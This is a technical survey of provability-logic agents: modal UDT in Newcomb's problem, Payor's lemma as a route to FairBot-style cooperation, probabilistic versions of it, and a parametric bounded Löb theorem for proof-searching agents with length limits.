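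| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing yields $1,001,000: □(a ∨ □a) | true | true | false | false |
| One-boxing yields $1,001,000: □¬a | true | true | true | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000,000: □a | true | false | false | false |
| One-boxing yields $1,000,000: □(a → □a) | true | true | true | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000: □(¬a → ¬□a) | true | false | false | false |
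| One-boxing yields $0: □(a → ¬□a) | true | true | true | true |
| Action | two | two | one | one |

This agent one-boxes from height 2, but the closed box is empty because PA does not prove that the agent one-boxes. The agent acts on a correct proof that one-boxing yields $0, and it gets $0, the worst payoff. Two-boxing would yield $1,000, but PA can't prove this because at height 0 the agent two-boxes and □a is true.

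Provability in PA+1 does not depend on height 0. An agent that tests two-boxing first and searches in PA+1 takes both boxes at heights 0 and 1, one box at height 2, and both boxes from height 3 up, so it gets $1,000. A version that searches in PA but skips the pointless search for the worst payoff takes its default action from height 3 up.

None of these agents gets the million. Suppose PA proved that such an agent one-boxes. It would then also prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, because an implication with a false antecedent is true. The agent looks for the largest payoff first, so it would find this proof and two-box, and PA would have proved something false.

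An agent that always one-boxes gets the million, but not if the predictor instead fills the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent two-boxes. No modal agent can get the box filled in both problems, because every modal agent takes the same action in both at height 0. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent one-boxes in the first problem and two-boxes in the second.

Height 0 can also make modal UDT misjudge an action. Suppose a safe action always yields an intermediate payoff, while a risky one yields the best payoff unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields the worst. Since PA is sound, any agent that takes the risky action gets the best payoff. But if modal UDT tests the risky action first, it takes that action only at height 0. Every sentence counts as provable there, including the sentence that the agent will not take the risky action, so the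 action yields the worst payoff at that height. PA therefore proves that the risky action would yield the worst payoff, and the agent chooses the safe one.

An agent may also take the same action for a hundred heights before switching. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a choice between a safe action that yields 5 and a gamble. The gamble yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent will take the safe action, and 0 otherwise. The agent first looks for a proof that the gamble yields 10. This search succeeds at heights 0 to 101, so the agent gambles there. From height 102 it takes the safe action, which is therefore its actual choice. PA+102 proves this, but the predictor's theory, PA+100, does not. The post uses a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger theory after each failed search, but the ordinary version switches at the same height.

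### The evaluator and the whiteboard proof

Tables like these are easy to get wrong by hand, since one wrong entry affects every later column. Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program does the calculation automatically. *A primer on provability logic* left open whether the same techniques would work for UDT.

In February 2015 two researchers extended the program to modal UDT. The agent took only a few lines of code. They ran the program on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses PA, and it calculated that modal UDT takes its default action.

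This contradicted a result that the researchers thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They had written the code quickly and did not vouch for it, but when they rechecked the proof, they found an error, and the corrected proof agreed with the program. Their answer matches the first of the two Newcomb tables. That answer does not hold for every version of modal UDT, since an agent that tests two-boxing first and searches all four payoffs one-boxes whatever its default is.

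## Payor's lemma, a simpler route to cooperation

Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate, but its proof relies on a self-referential sentence that appears in neither program. In February 2023 Critch published a shorter argument in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*. It uses programs with a slightly different rule, and it replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor:

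If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Let x be the sentence that all the players cooperate. Then □x → x means that if PA proves that they all cooperate, they do. The lemma applies to players who all cooperate if PA proves this implication.

### Two short proofs

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, from line 1 |
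| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 5 and 3 |

The eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence ψ with the diagonal lemma and uses internal necessitation, □φ → □□φ. Payor's proof uses neither, but the players still need the diagonal lemma because their programs have to refer to x.

Payor's lemma makes a stronger assumption than Löb's theorem, which assumes only line 4. Löb's theorem gives x directly from that line, so the lemma proves nothing about PA that Löb's theorem does not. Its advantage is that it holds for more interpretations of □. For example, adding Löb's theorem to a logic of knowledge with the axiom □x → x would make the logic inconsistent, but Payor's lemma already holds there. Necessitation gives □(□x → x), so x follows from the lemma's assumption by modus ponens.

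A reader of Critch's post gave a proof with Kripke models. Suppose □(□x → x) → x is true at every world of a model, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world w where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w, a contradiction.

This argument uses the assumption, call it A, only at u and v. GL therefore proves A ∧ □A → x, and a proof of A in PA yields a proof of x. The argument doesn't require the arrows to be transitive or the paths to be finite, so the lemma also holds in K, which lacks Löb's axiom.

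### Cooperation in groups

Critch applies the lemma to three agents, which may search for proofs in three different theories that extend PA. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the sentences that each agent cooperates, and let E be A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in the three theories, and ■X for □₁X ∧ □₂X ∧ □₃X, so that ■X means that all three theories prove X. Suppose PA proves

- □₁(■E → E) → A₁
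- □₂(■E → E) → A₂
- □₃(■E → E) → A₃

Each agent cooperates if its theory proves ■E → E, where E means that all three agents cooperate and ■E means that all three theories prove E. Together the three conditions give ■(■E → E) → E. The box ■ satisfies necessitation and distribution because □₁, □₂ and □₃ do, so Payor's lemma gives E. The same argument works for any finite number of agents.

Critch describes this proof as about three times shorter than one based on Löb's theorem, counting about 6 lines of logic against about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem and then uses it. The ratio depends on how finely one divides the steps. The eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem and the four-line argument for two FairBots come to 15 lines, while Payor's lemma and its application to the group come to about 8. If one can cite Löb's theorem without proving it, using Payor's lemma saves hardly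 any lines.

Critch also considers a more direct strategy, in which each agent cooperates if it can prove that the other two do. This leads to cooperation too, but he objects that the proof needs much more nesting, with one agent reasoning about what the second thinks about the third. A proof that uses Löb's theorem doesn't show this nesting explicitly. If all three agents use PA, □E implies that PA proves each pair's cooperation, so each agent cooperates. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

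Readers of the post noticed that an agent using the group strategy would also cooperate if it proved that no proof of E exists, because ■E → E would then follow trivially. One reader asked why anyone would build an agent with such a self-destructive property. The reply was that PA can never prove that E has no proof, which follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of cooperation avoids Löb's theorem, but the proof that nobody can exploit the agents relies on it. Suppose an agent cooperates only if PA proves □E → E. If it cooperates, PA proves E by Löb's theorem, and since PA is sound, everyone else cooperates too. Without Löb's theorem this protection can fail. For example, in a logic where □E → E is an axiom, the agent would cooperate whatever the others did.

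### The two-player version is FairBot

In a version for two players, the program checks only its opponent's move. Let f be the sentence that the program cooperates and o the sentence that its opponent cooperates with it. The program's rule is

f ↔ □(□f → o).

The program cooperates exactly when PA proves the statement "if PA proves that this program cooperates, then the opponent cooperates." In the comments on Critch's post, Payor explained that he considered the opponent's reasoning but assumed that whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes. This assumption stops the regress.

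Suppose the opponent has the same rule, so that o ↔ □(□o → f). A short derivation shows that f is provable:

1. □f → □(□o → f), by necessitation and distribution, since f implies □o → f.
2. □f → o, from line 1 and the opponent's rule.
3. □(□f → o), by necessitation.
4. f, from line 3 and the program's own rule.

The same steps with f and o exchanged prove o, so both players cooperate. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a forum post from August 2026, describes this reasoning in terms of betrayal, where a player *betrays* its opponent if it defects even though the opponent provably cooperates. A player with the new rule defects exactly when it cannot rule out that its opponent will betray it. Line 2 shows that such a player never betrays anyone, and line 4 shows that another player with the same rule can therefore safely cooperate.

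The rule looks new, but the fixed-point theorem shows that it is FairBot's. The right-hand side begins with a box, so we solve the equation by replacing the f inside with ⊤. This gives □(□⊤ → o), which is equivalent to □o. To check the solution, we put □o for f and show that GL proves

□o ↔ □(□□o → o).

From left to right, o implies (□□o → o), so □o implies □(□□o → o) by necessitation and distribution. From right to left, □o implies □□o, so (□□o → o) implies (□o → o). Hence □(□□o → o) implies □(□o → o), which implies □o by Löb's axiom. Since fixed points are unique, PA proves f ↔ □o for every opponent, which is FairBot's defining equivalence.

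The new program therefore differs from FairBot only in how its code is written. Modal agents respond to both in the same way, although an opponent that checks for one exact source code can distinguish them. If all the agents use PA and cooperate only under Critch's condition, the group strategy is also equivalent to the direct strategy that Critch set aside because its proof was longer. In that case □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E, and solving each agent's equation shows that it cooperates exactly when PA proves that all the others do.

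A comment under the 2023 post had already derived the two-player equivalence. Since f is equivalent to a boxed sentence, it implies □f and □□f. By distribution, f also implies □□f → □o, and therefore □o. In the other direction, □o implies □(□f → o), which is f. So any program with the new rule also satisfies FairBot's rule, and proving this takes only internal necessitation and the two principles that Payor's lemma uses. Only the proof of the converse, that FairBot satisfies the new rule, needs Löb's theorem.

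This asymmetry explains why cooperation is easier to prove from the new rule. In a model with a single world that sees itself, which GL does not allow, a boxed sentence has the same truth value as the sentence inside the box. The rules of two FairBots become f ↔ o and o ↔ f, which hold if both agents defect. The new rule becomes f ↔ (f → o), which fails if f is false, because f → o is then true. So the new rule excludes mutual defection even at this world, but we need Löb's theorem to exclude it for FairBots.

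### The forum discussion of 2026

In *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026), the forum user transhumanist_atom_understander proposed the two-player program as an alternative to FairBot. The post assumes that the program defects against its copy and tries to build a model where this happens. If f is false at the starting world, then □f is true and o is false at some second world accessible from it. By the opponent's rule, □o is true and f is false at a third world accessible from the second. But □f at the second world makes f true at the third, which is a contradiction. The author interprets the second world as the program's simulation of its opponent, and the third as the simulated opponent's simulation of the program.

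The contradiction appears two steps from the starting world. For the original FairBot, the author needed four steps and had to add the sentence from Löb's proof by hand. But that method uses the transitivity of GL's models, though not their lack of infinite paths. The height-by-height calculation uses both and needs only two columns for the same match.

*How to read tableaux* (1 July 2026) still contrasted the new program's simple mechanism with the difficulty of the original. On 18 July its author posted *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. In August, *Is there only one FairBot* noted that Slepnev's rule also reduces to FairBot's, and asked whether FairBot is the only unexploitable level-0 modal agent that cooperates with itself.

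A reader who worked on the question with the AI model Claude found that the answer is yes for formulas without nested boxes. Every unexploitable formula of this kind is equivalent to ⊥, □⊥, □o ∧ ¬□⊥ or □o, and only □o cooperates with itself. The answer is no if nested boxes are allowed. An agent with the formula □□o cooperates with its copy by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable because PA is sound. But it cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 and 1, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against this agent, although PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.

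The March discussion also included an attempt to build a new PrudentBot that does not consult DefectBot. The proposed rule was

f ↔ □(□f → o) ∧ □(□¬f → ¬o).

The program is meant to cooperate if its opponent would respond to a proof of cooperation by cooperating and to a proof of defection by defecting. Its author later realized that it fails to cooperate with FairBot, because it would need a consistency assumption inside the simulation. In fact, it defects against every opponent. Here f means that the program cooperates, and o means that its opponent does. If PA is inconsistent, PA proves both f and ¬f, so the two conditions imply □(□⊥ → o) and □(□⊥ → ¬o). Together these give □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. Conversely, □⊥ makes both conditions true. So f is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, and the program defects.

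### From proof to probability

Payor's lemma may be more useful to agents that are uncertain. *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, gives two reasons for interest in the lemma, its simplicity and a possible probabilistic version. Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief. Abram Demski pointed out in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* in March 2023 that this frees agents from the Löbian obstacle but also removes the usual proof that they cooperate.

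Demski lets □x mean that x has a probability above a fixed threshold c, between 0 and 1. Ordinary distribution then fails. If c is 0.9, and x and x → y each have probability 0.92, the probability of y may be as low as 0.84. But Payor's proof uses distribution only at line 2, where it is applied to the tautology x → (□x → x). That step needs only a weaker rule, that if the theory proves x → y, it also proves that y is at least as probable as x, and hence that □x → □y. Necessitation holds because the theory assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves. The other lines are unchanged.

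This proves the lemma from two assumptions about probability. The assumptions are consistent with each other, since assigning probability 1 to every sentence satisfies both. Demski left open whether they are also consistent with the other usual laws of probability, because the theory can form sentences that refer to their own probabilities.

In November 2023 a student of Demski's, writing as yudhister, offered an answer in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma*. The post uses a framework of Paul Christiano's in which a theory can describe its own probabilities almost exactly, and it treats a sentence as provable if it has probability 1. The author concluded that agents with different thresholds cooperate once the evidence for group cooperation exceeds every agent's threshold, but later added a note that the framing was "somewhat confused and should not be taken literally",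 while standing by some of the core intuitions.

The proof has a gap when the probability of x is exactly the threshold c. It treats □x → □y as trivially true whenever the probability of x is not above c, but Christiano's framework guarantees that the theory assigns probability 1 to this implication only if the probability of x is strictly below c. Self-referential sentences can have probability exactly c. For example, a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is at most c must have probability c, because any higher or lower probability would lead to a contradiction.

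Even if the lemma holds, the group strategy is unsafe for such agents. Suppose an agent is in a group with DefectBot. The theory proves that E is false, so by the ordinary laws of probability it proves that E has probability 0, and hence ¬□E. Then □E → E is provable and has probability 1, which meets the agent's condition, so the agent cooperates with DefectBot. The original version avoids this because PA cannot prove that a sentence is unprovable, but a theory that can calculate its own probabilities does not have this limitation.

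Demski compared the two results again in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), where he calls □x belief in x and □(□x → x) trust in that belief. Belief and trust are equivalent in GL by Löb's axiom, but in the probabilistic case someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Payor's lemma therefore suggests making trust lead to the desired outcome, whereas Löb's theorem suggests making belief do so. Critch's agents follow Payor's strategy in a game where everyone already knows what counts as cooperation. Demski has not found a general decision procedure that does this for other problems.

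## Löb's theorem when proofs have limited length

FairBot needs to search for proofs without limit, and some readers of the early work suspected that its cooperation resulted from infinite computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) reports that these readers objected to devices such as halting oracles and worried that not every result would carry over to finite computations. Critch (2016) answered them with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that infinite resources are "not to blame for the weirdness" of these agents and suspected that reasoning systems other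 than formal logic could behave the same way.

### A FairBot that stops searching

FairBotₖ takes the source code of an opponent X and checks every text of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of these texts is a PA proof that X cooperates with FairBotₖ, and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The limit has to count characters, not lines, because a line can be arbitrarily long and a search through all proofs of k lines would never end.

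If k is too small, the program fails to prove even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror-image program CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of 10⁹ characters, around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

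FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot at every k, because a sound theory cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. Its match against a copy of itself is harder to predict. Both copies always halt, so the match has a definite outcome, which is mutual defection if no proof of cooperation fits within k characters. Such a proof would have to establish the result of a search through all texts of up to k characters, including the proof itself. A natural guess is that any proof of cooperation is longer than k characters, so both searches fail.

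Löb's theorem does not refute this guess, because it guarantees that a proof exists but puts no limit on its length. FairBotₖ's definition also doesn't give the theorem's usual assumption, □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy. It gives only □ₖφ → φ, where □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. This is weaker because a proof of φ might be longer than k characters.

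Löb's theorem becomes false if □ is replaced with □ₖ throughout, because PA ⊢ □ₖφ → φ does not guarantee PA ⊢ φ. For any particular k, PA can verify that none of the finitely many texts of at most k characters proves ⊥. So PA proves ¬□ₖ⊥, which is the same as □ₖ⊥ → ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥. PA cannot prove the single statement that ¬□ₖ⊥ holds for *every* k, since this amounts to its own consistency. Critch therefore treats k as a variable and requires one proof that covers all its values, which is why the theorem is called "parametric".

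### What each rule costs

Critch's proof system extends PA with features that keep proofs short. It has a name for every computable function, and a proof may introduce abbreviations. It can also write a number k in binary, which takes about lg k characters (lg is the base-2 logarithm). PA's basic notation applies the successor symbol k times to 0, which takes more than k characters, so k itself would not fit in a proof within FairBotₖ's length limit. Below, O(lg k) means any length that is at most a fixed multiple of lg k.

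Proof length grows mainly when PA proves that a proof exists. Suppose φ has a proof of n characters. To prove □ₙφ, one can write down the code of that proof and verify each of its steps inside PA. E(n) is an upper bound on the length of the resulting proof. The steps in the proof of Löb's theorem then have the following lengths.

| Rule | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| Necessitation | If φ has a proof of n characters, then □ₙφ has a proof of at most E(n) characters. |
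| Distribution | PA ⊢ □ₘ(φ → χ) → (□ₙφ → □ᵣχ), where r is m + n plus a constant. |
| Internal necessitation | PA ⊢ □ₙφ → □ᵣ□ₙφ, where r = E(n). |
| Instantiation | If ∀k φ(k) has a proof of n characters, then PA ⊢ ∀k □ᵣφ(k), where r = n + O(lg k). |

Distribution joins a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adds a step of modus ponens. The last line of the new proof is χ, which may be long, but abbreviating it keeps the added length constant. Without abbreviations, the last line would add at most m characters, because the proof of φ → χ already contains χ.

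Instantiation, which has no counterpart in the unbounded proof, turns a general proof into a proof about one particular k. Only the numeral grows with k, and it gains one binary digit when k doubles.

The size of E depends on how numbers encode proofs. One can code formulas as products of prime powers, as in the example where 0 = 0 has the code 2430, and then code a proof by using the codes of its formulas as exponents. The number of digits in a proof's code is then at least exponential in the length of its formulas. *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (Stevens, 2016) avoids this by reading the text of a proof as a number in base 256, so that the code is about as long as the text.

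Critch and colleagues assume that E(n) is at most a constant times n. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a bound for a specific proof system, which they formalized in Lean. In their system, proof length counts every symbol and abbreviations are not allowed. They showed that the proof length required for internal necessitation is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This step took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. The polynomial bound is much weaker than a linear one but is enough for the theorem.

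### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be a formula whose only free variable is k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose that for some number k₁

PA ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□ₛp(k) → p(k)), where s = f(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that

PA ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

The assumption is that PA can prove a single statement covering all large k: if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

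"Fast enough" means that for every constant c, f(k) is greater than E(c × lg k) once k is large enough. A sentence about the number k takes about lg k characters to write down, and the argument has to prove that a somewhat longer proof about k exists. The limit f(k) must leave room for this, and the amount of room needed depends on E.

| E(n) | f(k) must eventually exceed | Is f(k) = k enough? |
|---|---|---|
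| a multiple of n | every multiple of lg k | yes |
| n¹⁶ | every multiple of (lg k)¹⁶ | yes |
| 2ⁿ | every power of k | no |

Without a condition like this, the theorem would be false. In a system without abbreviations, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. If f(k) is less than the length of p(k), then p(k) has no proof within the limit, and PA can prove this by comparing lengths. So □ₛp(k) is provably false, and PA proves □ₛp(k) → p(k) even if p(k) is absurd, such as k ≠ k. For this reason, f(k) has to exceed *every* multiple of lg k when E is linear. The simplified statement of the theorem by Critch and colleagues requires only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak.

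Levine notes that the proof system must also be able to prove that f grows. For example, a program for f could check, on input k, whether any number up to k codes a PA proof of ⊥, and return k if none does and 0 otherwise. PA is consistent, so f(k) is always k. Let p(k) be the sentence that no number up to k codes a proof of ⊥. If p(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 characters. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □ₛp(k) → p(k) for every k. If the theorem applied, PA would prove p(k) for all large k, and therefore its own consistency. The theorem does not apply because PA cannot prove that this program's output grows. PA can prove that f grows when f(k) is simply written as k.

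### The proof, with its lengths

The proof follows the eleven lines of the unbounded one, but the self-referential sentence ψ becomes a formula ψ(k). It comes from the *parametric diagonal lemma*, which also supplied FairBot's own formula. For any formula A(n, k), the lemma gives a formula ψ(k) such that

PA ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ A(⌜ψ⌝, k)).

The proof is the same as for the ordinary diagonal lemma, except that every formula keeps a second slot open for k.

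The proof also needs a second limit, g(k), for the proofs of ψ(k). g(k) must grow faster than every multiple of lg k, but slowly enough that g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(lg k) stays below f(k) for large k. If f(k) is k and E is a polynomial, g(k) = (lg k)² works. Below, s is f(k) and t is g(k). The proof applies the lemma to the formula "if putting k into the formula with code n gives a sentence with a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". For all large enough k, PA then proves the following.

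| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ₛp(k) → p(k) | assumption |
| 2 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₜψ(k) → p(k)) | parametric diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □ᵤ(ψ(k) → (□ₜψ(k) → p(k))), with u = O(lg k) | instantiation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ₜψ(k) → □ᵥ(□ₜψ(k) → p(k)), with v = t + O(lg k) | distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ₜψ(k) → □ₑ□ₜψ(k), with e = E(t) | internal necessitation |
| 6 | □ₜψ(k) → □ᵣp(k), with r = t + E(t) + O(lg k) | distribution, from lines 4 and 5 |
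| 7 | □ₜψ(k) → □ₛp(k) | line 6, since r is at most s |
| 8 | □ₜψ(k) → p(k) | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | ψ(k) | line 8, and line 2 read right to left |
| 10 | □ₜψ(k) | instantiation, from line 9 |
| 11 | p(k) | lines 8 and 10 |

Line 6 adds up the characters needed to turn a proof of ψ(k) into a proof of p(k). The first t characters are the proof of ψ(k), the next E(t) show that this proof exists, and the remaining O(lg k) adapt the general argument to the particular k. By the choice of g, the total is below f(k) once k passes some threshold, which gives line 7. This step requires the growth of f to be provable, because PA has to verify the inequality.

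Length also matters in line 10. Lines 1 to 9 form a single proof that covers every k above the first threshold, so its length is a fixed number N. Instantiating it at a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with N + O(lg k) characters. Because g(k) grows faster than any multiple of lg k, this length is at most g(k) for all k above a second, possibly larger threshold. If each k needed a separate proof of ψ(k), the lengths of these proofs might outgrow g(k), in which case line 10 would fail.

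The threshold k̂ is an ordinary number, though Stevens worried that it might be nonstandard and therefore useless in practice. PA has *nonstandard models*, structures that satisfy all its axioms but also contain elements larger than every ordinary number, and no first-order theory can exclude them. If k̂ were one of these elements, no program that halts after an ordinary number of steps would have a limit above k̂. But the theorem's statement that "there is a number k̂" is made outside PA. There, k̂ is chosen from the ordinary numbers, and its digits appear in the text of the PA proof. FairBotₖ checks texts one at a time, and whether a text is a valid proof doesn't depend on which models PA has.

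Critch and colleagues find the proof somewhat unsatisfying because ψ has little to do with the agents. They conjecture that a proof that refers to itself, beginning "This proof is a proof of C", could avoid ψ.

### Cooperation and defection within a limit

For FairBotₖ, let p(k) be the sentence [FBₖ(FBₖ) = C] and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. This follows from FairBotₖ's code by an argument that PA can formalize for all k at once, so PA proves ∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k)). By the theorem, PA proves p(k) for every k above some k̂, so the two copies cooperate for all such k.

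Anyone who guessed that the agents would defect overlooked how slowly the proof grows with k. When k doubles, the number of texts to search is roughly squared, but the proof only needs slightly longer numerals. The proof uses only the fact that the search would succeed if a short proof existed, so it doesn't have to describe the search step by step.

The same method works for a program that cooperates only with some probability. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, where q is at least 0.5. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. Let p(k) be the sentence that the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least q. The theorem again implies p(k) for large k, so the probability that both copies cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices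 are independent.

Some programs cooperate less than their rules suggest. DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had given as an easy exercise that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p(k) be the sentence that DIMCID(k) defects against a given opponent X. A proof of p(k) with at most k/2 characters can be extended in a few steps to a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, then X defects", since the "if" part is false. For large k the longer proof fits within k characters, so DIMCID(k) finds it and defects. The theorem, with f(k) = k/2 rounded down, then gives p(k). The argument does not depend on what X does. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* had already reported that a bounded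 program called IndignationBot defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

### Fair agents with different limits

Two copies of FairBotₖ have the same limit, and the code of each is only about lg k characters longer than a fixed text. Suppose instead that FairBotₘ plays against FairBotₙ, where n is much larger than m. FairBotₘ needs a proof about FairBotₙ, and the proof has to identify FairBotₙ's code, which contains the number n. If n has more than m binary digits, writing out n alone exceeds FairBotₘ's limit, so FairBotₘ defects, however simple FairBotₙ is in other respects.

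Critch solves this by letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let |X| be the number of characters in X's code, and let G be an increasing function. A family of agents Aₖ, one for each k, is *G-fair* if PA proves, for every k and every opponent X:

if [X(Aₖ) = C] has a proof of at most k + G(|X|) characters, then Aₖ cooperates with X.

A version of FairBotₖ that searches for proofs of up to k + G(|X|) characters is G-fair by definition. CooperateBot is also G-fair because it always cooperates. The definition does not require an agent to defect when it finds no proof, so G-fair agents can be exploitable, like CooperateBot. PrudentBot's rule is not G-fair because it requires defecting against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove.

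By the cooperation theorem, if Aₖ and Bₖ are G-fair families and G grows fast enough, there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate for all m and n greater than r. The two families may be in different programming languages and may have nothing in common beyond being G-fair. As in the bounded Löb theorem, "fast enough" means that for every constant c, G(l) eventually exceeds E(c × l), where l is the length of the opponent's code. E must also grow slowly enough that E(c × lg k) eventually stays below k, as it does for any polynomial E.

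To see why these conditions suffice, let p(m, n) be the sentence that Aₘ and Bₙ both cooperate, and suppose that n is at least as large as m. A proof about the pair contains numerals of about lg n characters, so Löb's argument requires limits greater than E(c × lg n) for some constant c. Bₙ's limit is at least n, which the condition on E makes large enough. Aₘ's limit may be small apart from the term G(|Bₙ|), but Bₙ's code contains the number n and so has at least about lg n characters. The condition on G therefore makes this limit large enough too. If m is larger, the same argument applies with the agents exchanged. So PA can show that a proof of p(m, n) within these limits would lead both agents to cooperate, and the proof of the bounded theorem, with two parameters instead of one, gives p(m, n).

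FairBotₖ thus cooperates with a wide range of programs, and it remains unexploitable at every k because PA is sound. But an opponent gains nothing by cooperating if FairBotₖ cannot verify that it will. Critch and colleagues give the example of "spaghetti code", which may cooperate without there being a short proof that it does. They point out that FairBotₖ therefore rewards easily verified cooperation, and also rewards other agents for rewarding it. They leave open under what conditions a population containing such programs would evolve until all its members were G-fair.

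### How large k has to be

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give a usable value for it. The lengths hidden in E, N and O(lg k) depend on the details of the proof system, and nobody has worked them all out. Duclaux and colleagues state their results for all sufficiently large k. They reason about all models of their theory to show that some of the necessary proofs exist, which gives no information about how long those proofs are.

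The size of k that the proof requires also depends heavily on the choice of g. Suppose, for illustration, that f(k) is k, N is a million characters, E(n) is 100n and each O(lg k) is at most 1,000 × lg k. With g(k) = (lg k)², line 10 holds only when lg k is above about 1,618, so k needs nearly 500 decimal digits. With g(k) = k/200, line 10 holds once k reaches about 206 million. If E(n) is n¹⁶ instead, k must be around 10⁹⁸ even with a good choice of g. These figures are upper limits from one method of proof, and real copies of FairBotₖ might cooperate at a much smaller k.

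Levine poses an open problem about how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, he suggests running a bounded proof search in a weak theory for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Critch and colleagues propose a version of GL that tracks proof lengths through every box. With such a logic, Barasz and Herreshoff's program could report how many characters each agent's search needs, as well as the agents' moves.

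Even a known threshold would not make the search practical. FairBotₖ, as defined, checks texts in alphabetical order, and their number grows exponentially with k, so no computer could finish at a limit of 206 million characters. However, the bounded theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies with a well-designed search could cooperate on an ordinary computer. It is harder to say how much the two programs could differ before such a search stopped working, since a proof prepared for one pair may not work for another.

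### Earlier work on the lengths of proofs

Logicians studied bounded provability long before anyone applied it to agents. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in a 1986 paper, asked how many characters a theory needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer. In PA, the statement to be proved is ¬□ₙ⊥. Friedman's and Pudlák's results are a finite counterpart of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Critch refers readers to Pudlák's 1998 survey *The Lengths of Proofs* for the theory of proof length measured in characters.

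A bounded form of Löb's theorem follows from such results just as the ordinary theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA has a proof of n characters that φ is true if φ has a proof of at most f(n) characters. Then PA with the extra axiom ¬φ can prove, in slightly more than n characters, that it has no contradiction shorter than about f(n). For a suitable f, a consistent theory cannot prove this so briefly, so the extended theory is inconsistent and PA proves φ. This version needs no parameter, because it limits the length of the assumption's proof as well. Critch's version gives one proof that covers all large k, which implies that every FairBotₖ with k above the threshold finds the proof it searches for within its own limit.

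## What bounded agents cannot easily prove: that no proof exists

The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that certain proof searches succeed, but many predictions depend on a search failing. For example, FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because no proof of at most k characters shows that DefectBot cooperates. This is obvious from outside PA, since DefectBot does not cooperate and PA proves only true sentences. But an agent trying to prove inside PA that no such proof exists cannot assume that PA is sound, or even consistent.

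The agent can still prove by brute force that no proof exists within the length limit, because there are only finitely many texts to check. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with the limit. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and a proof that checked them one by one would be at least that long.

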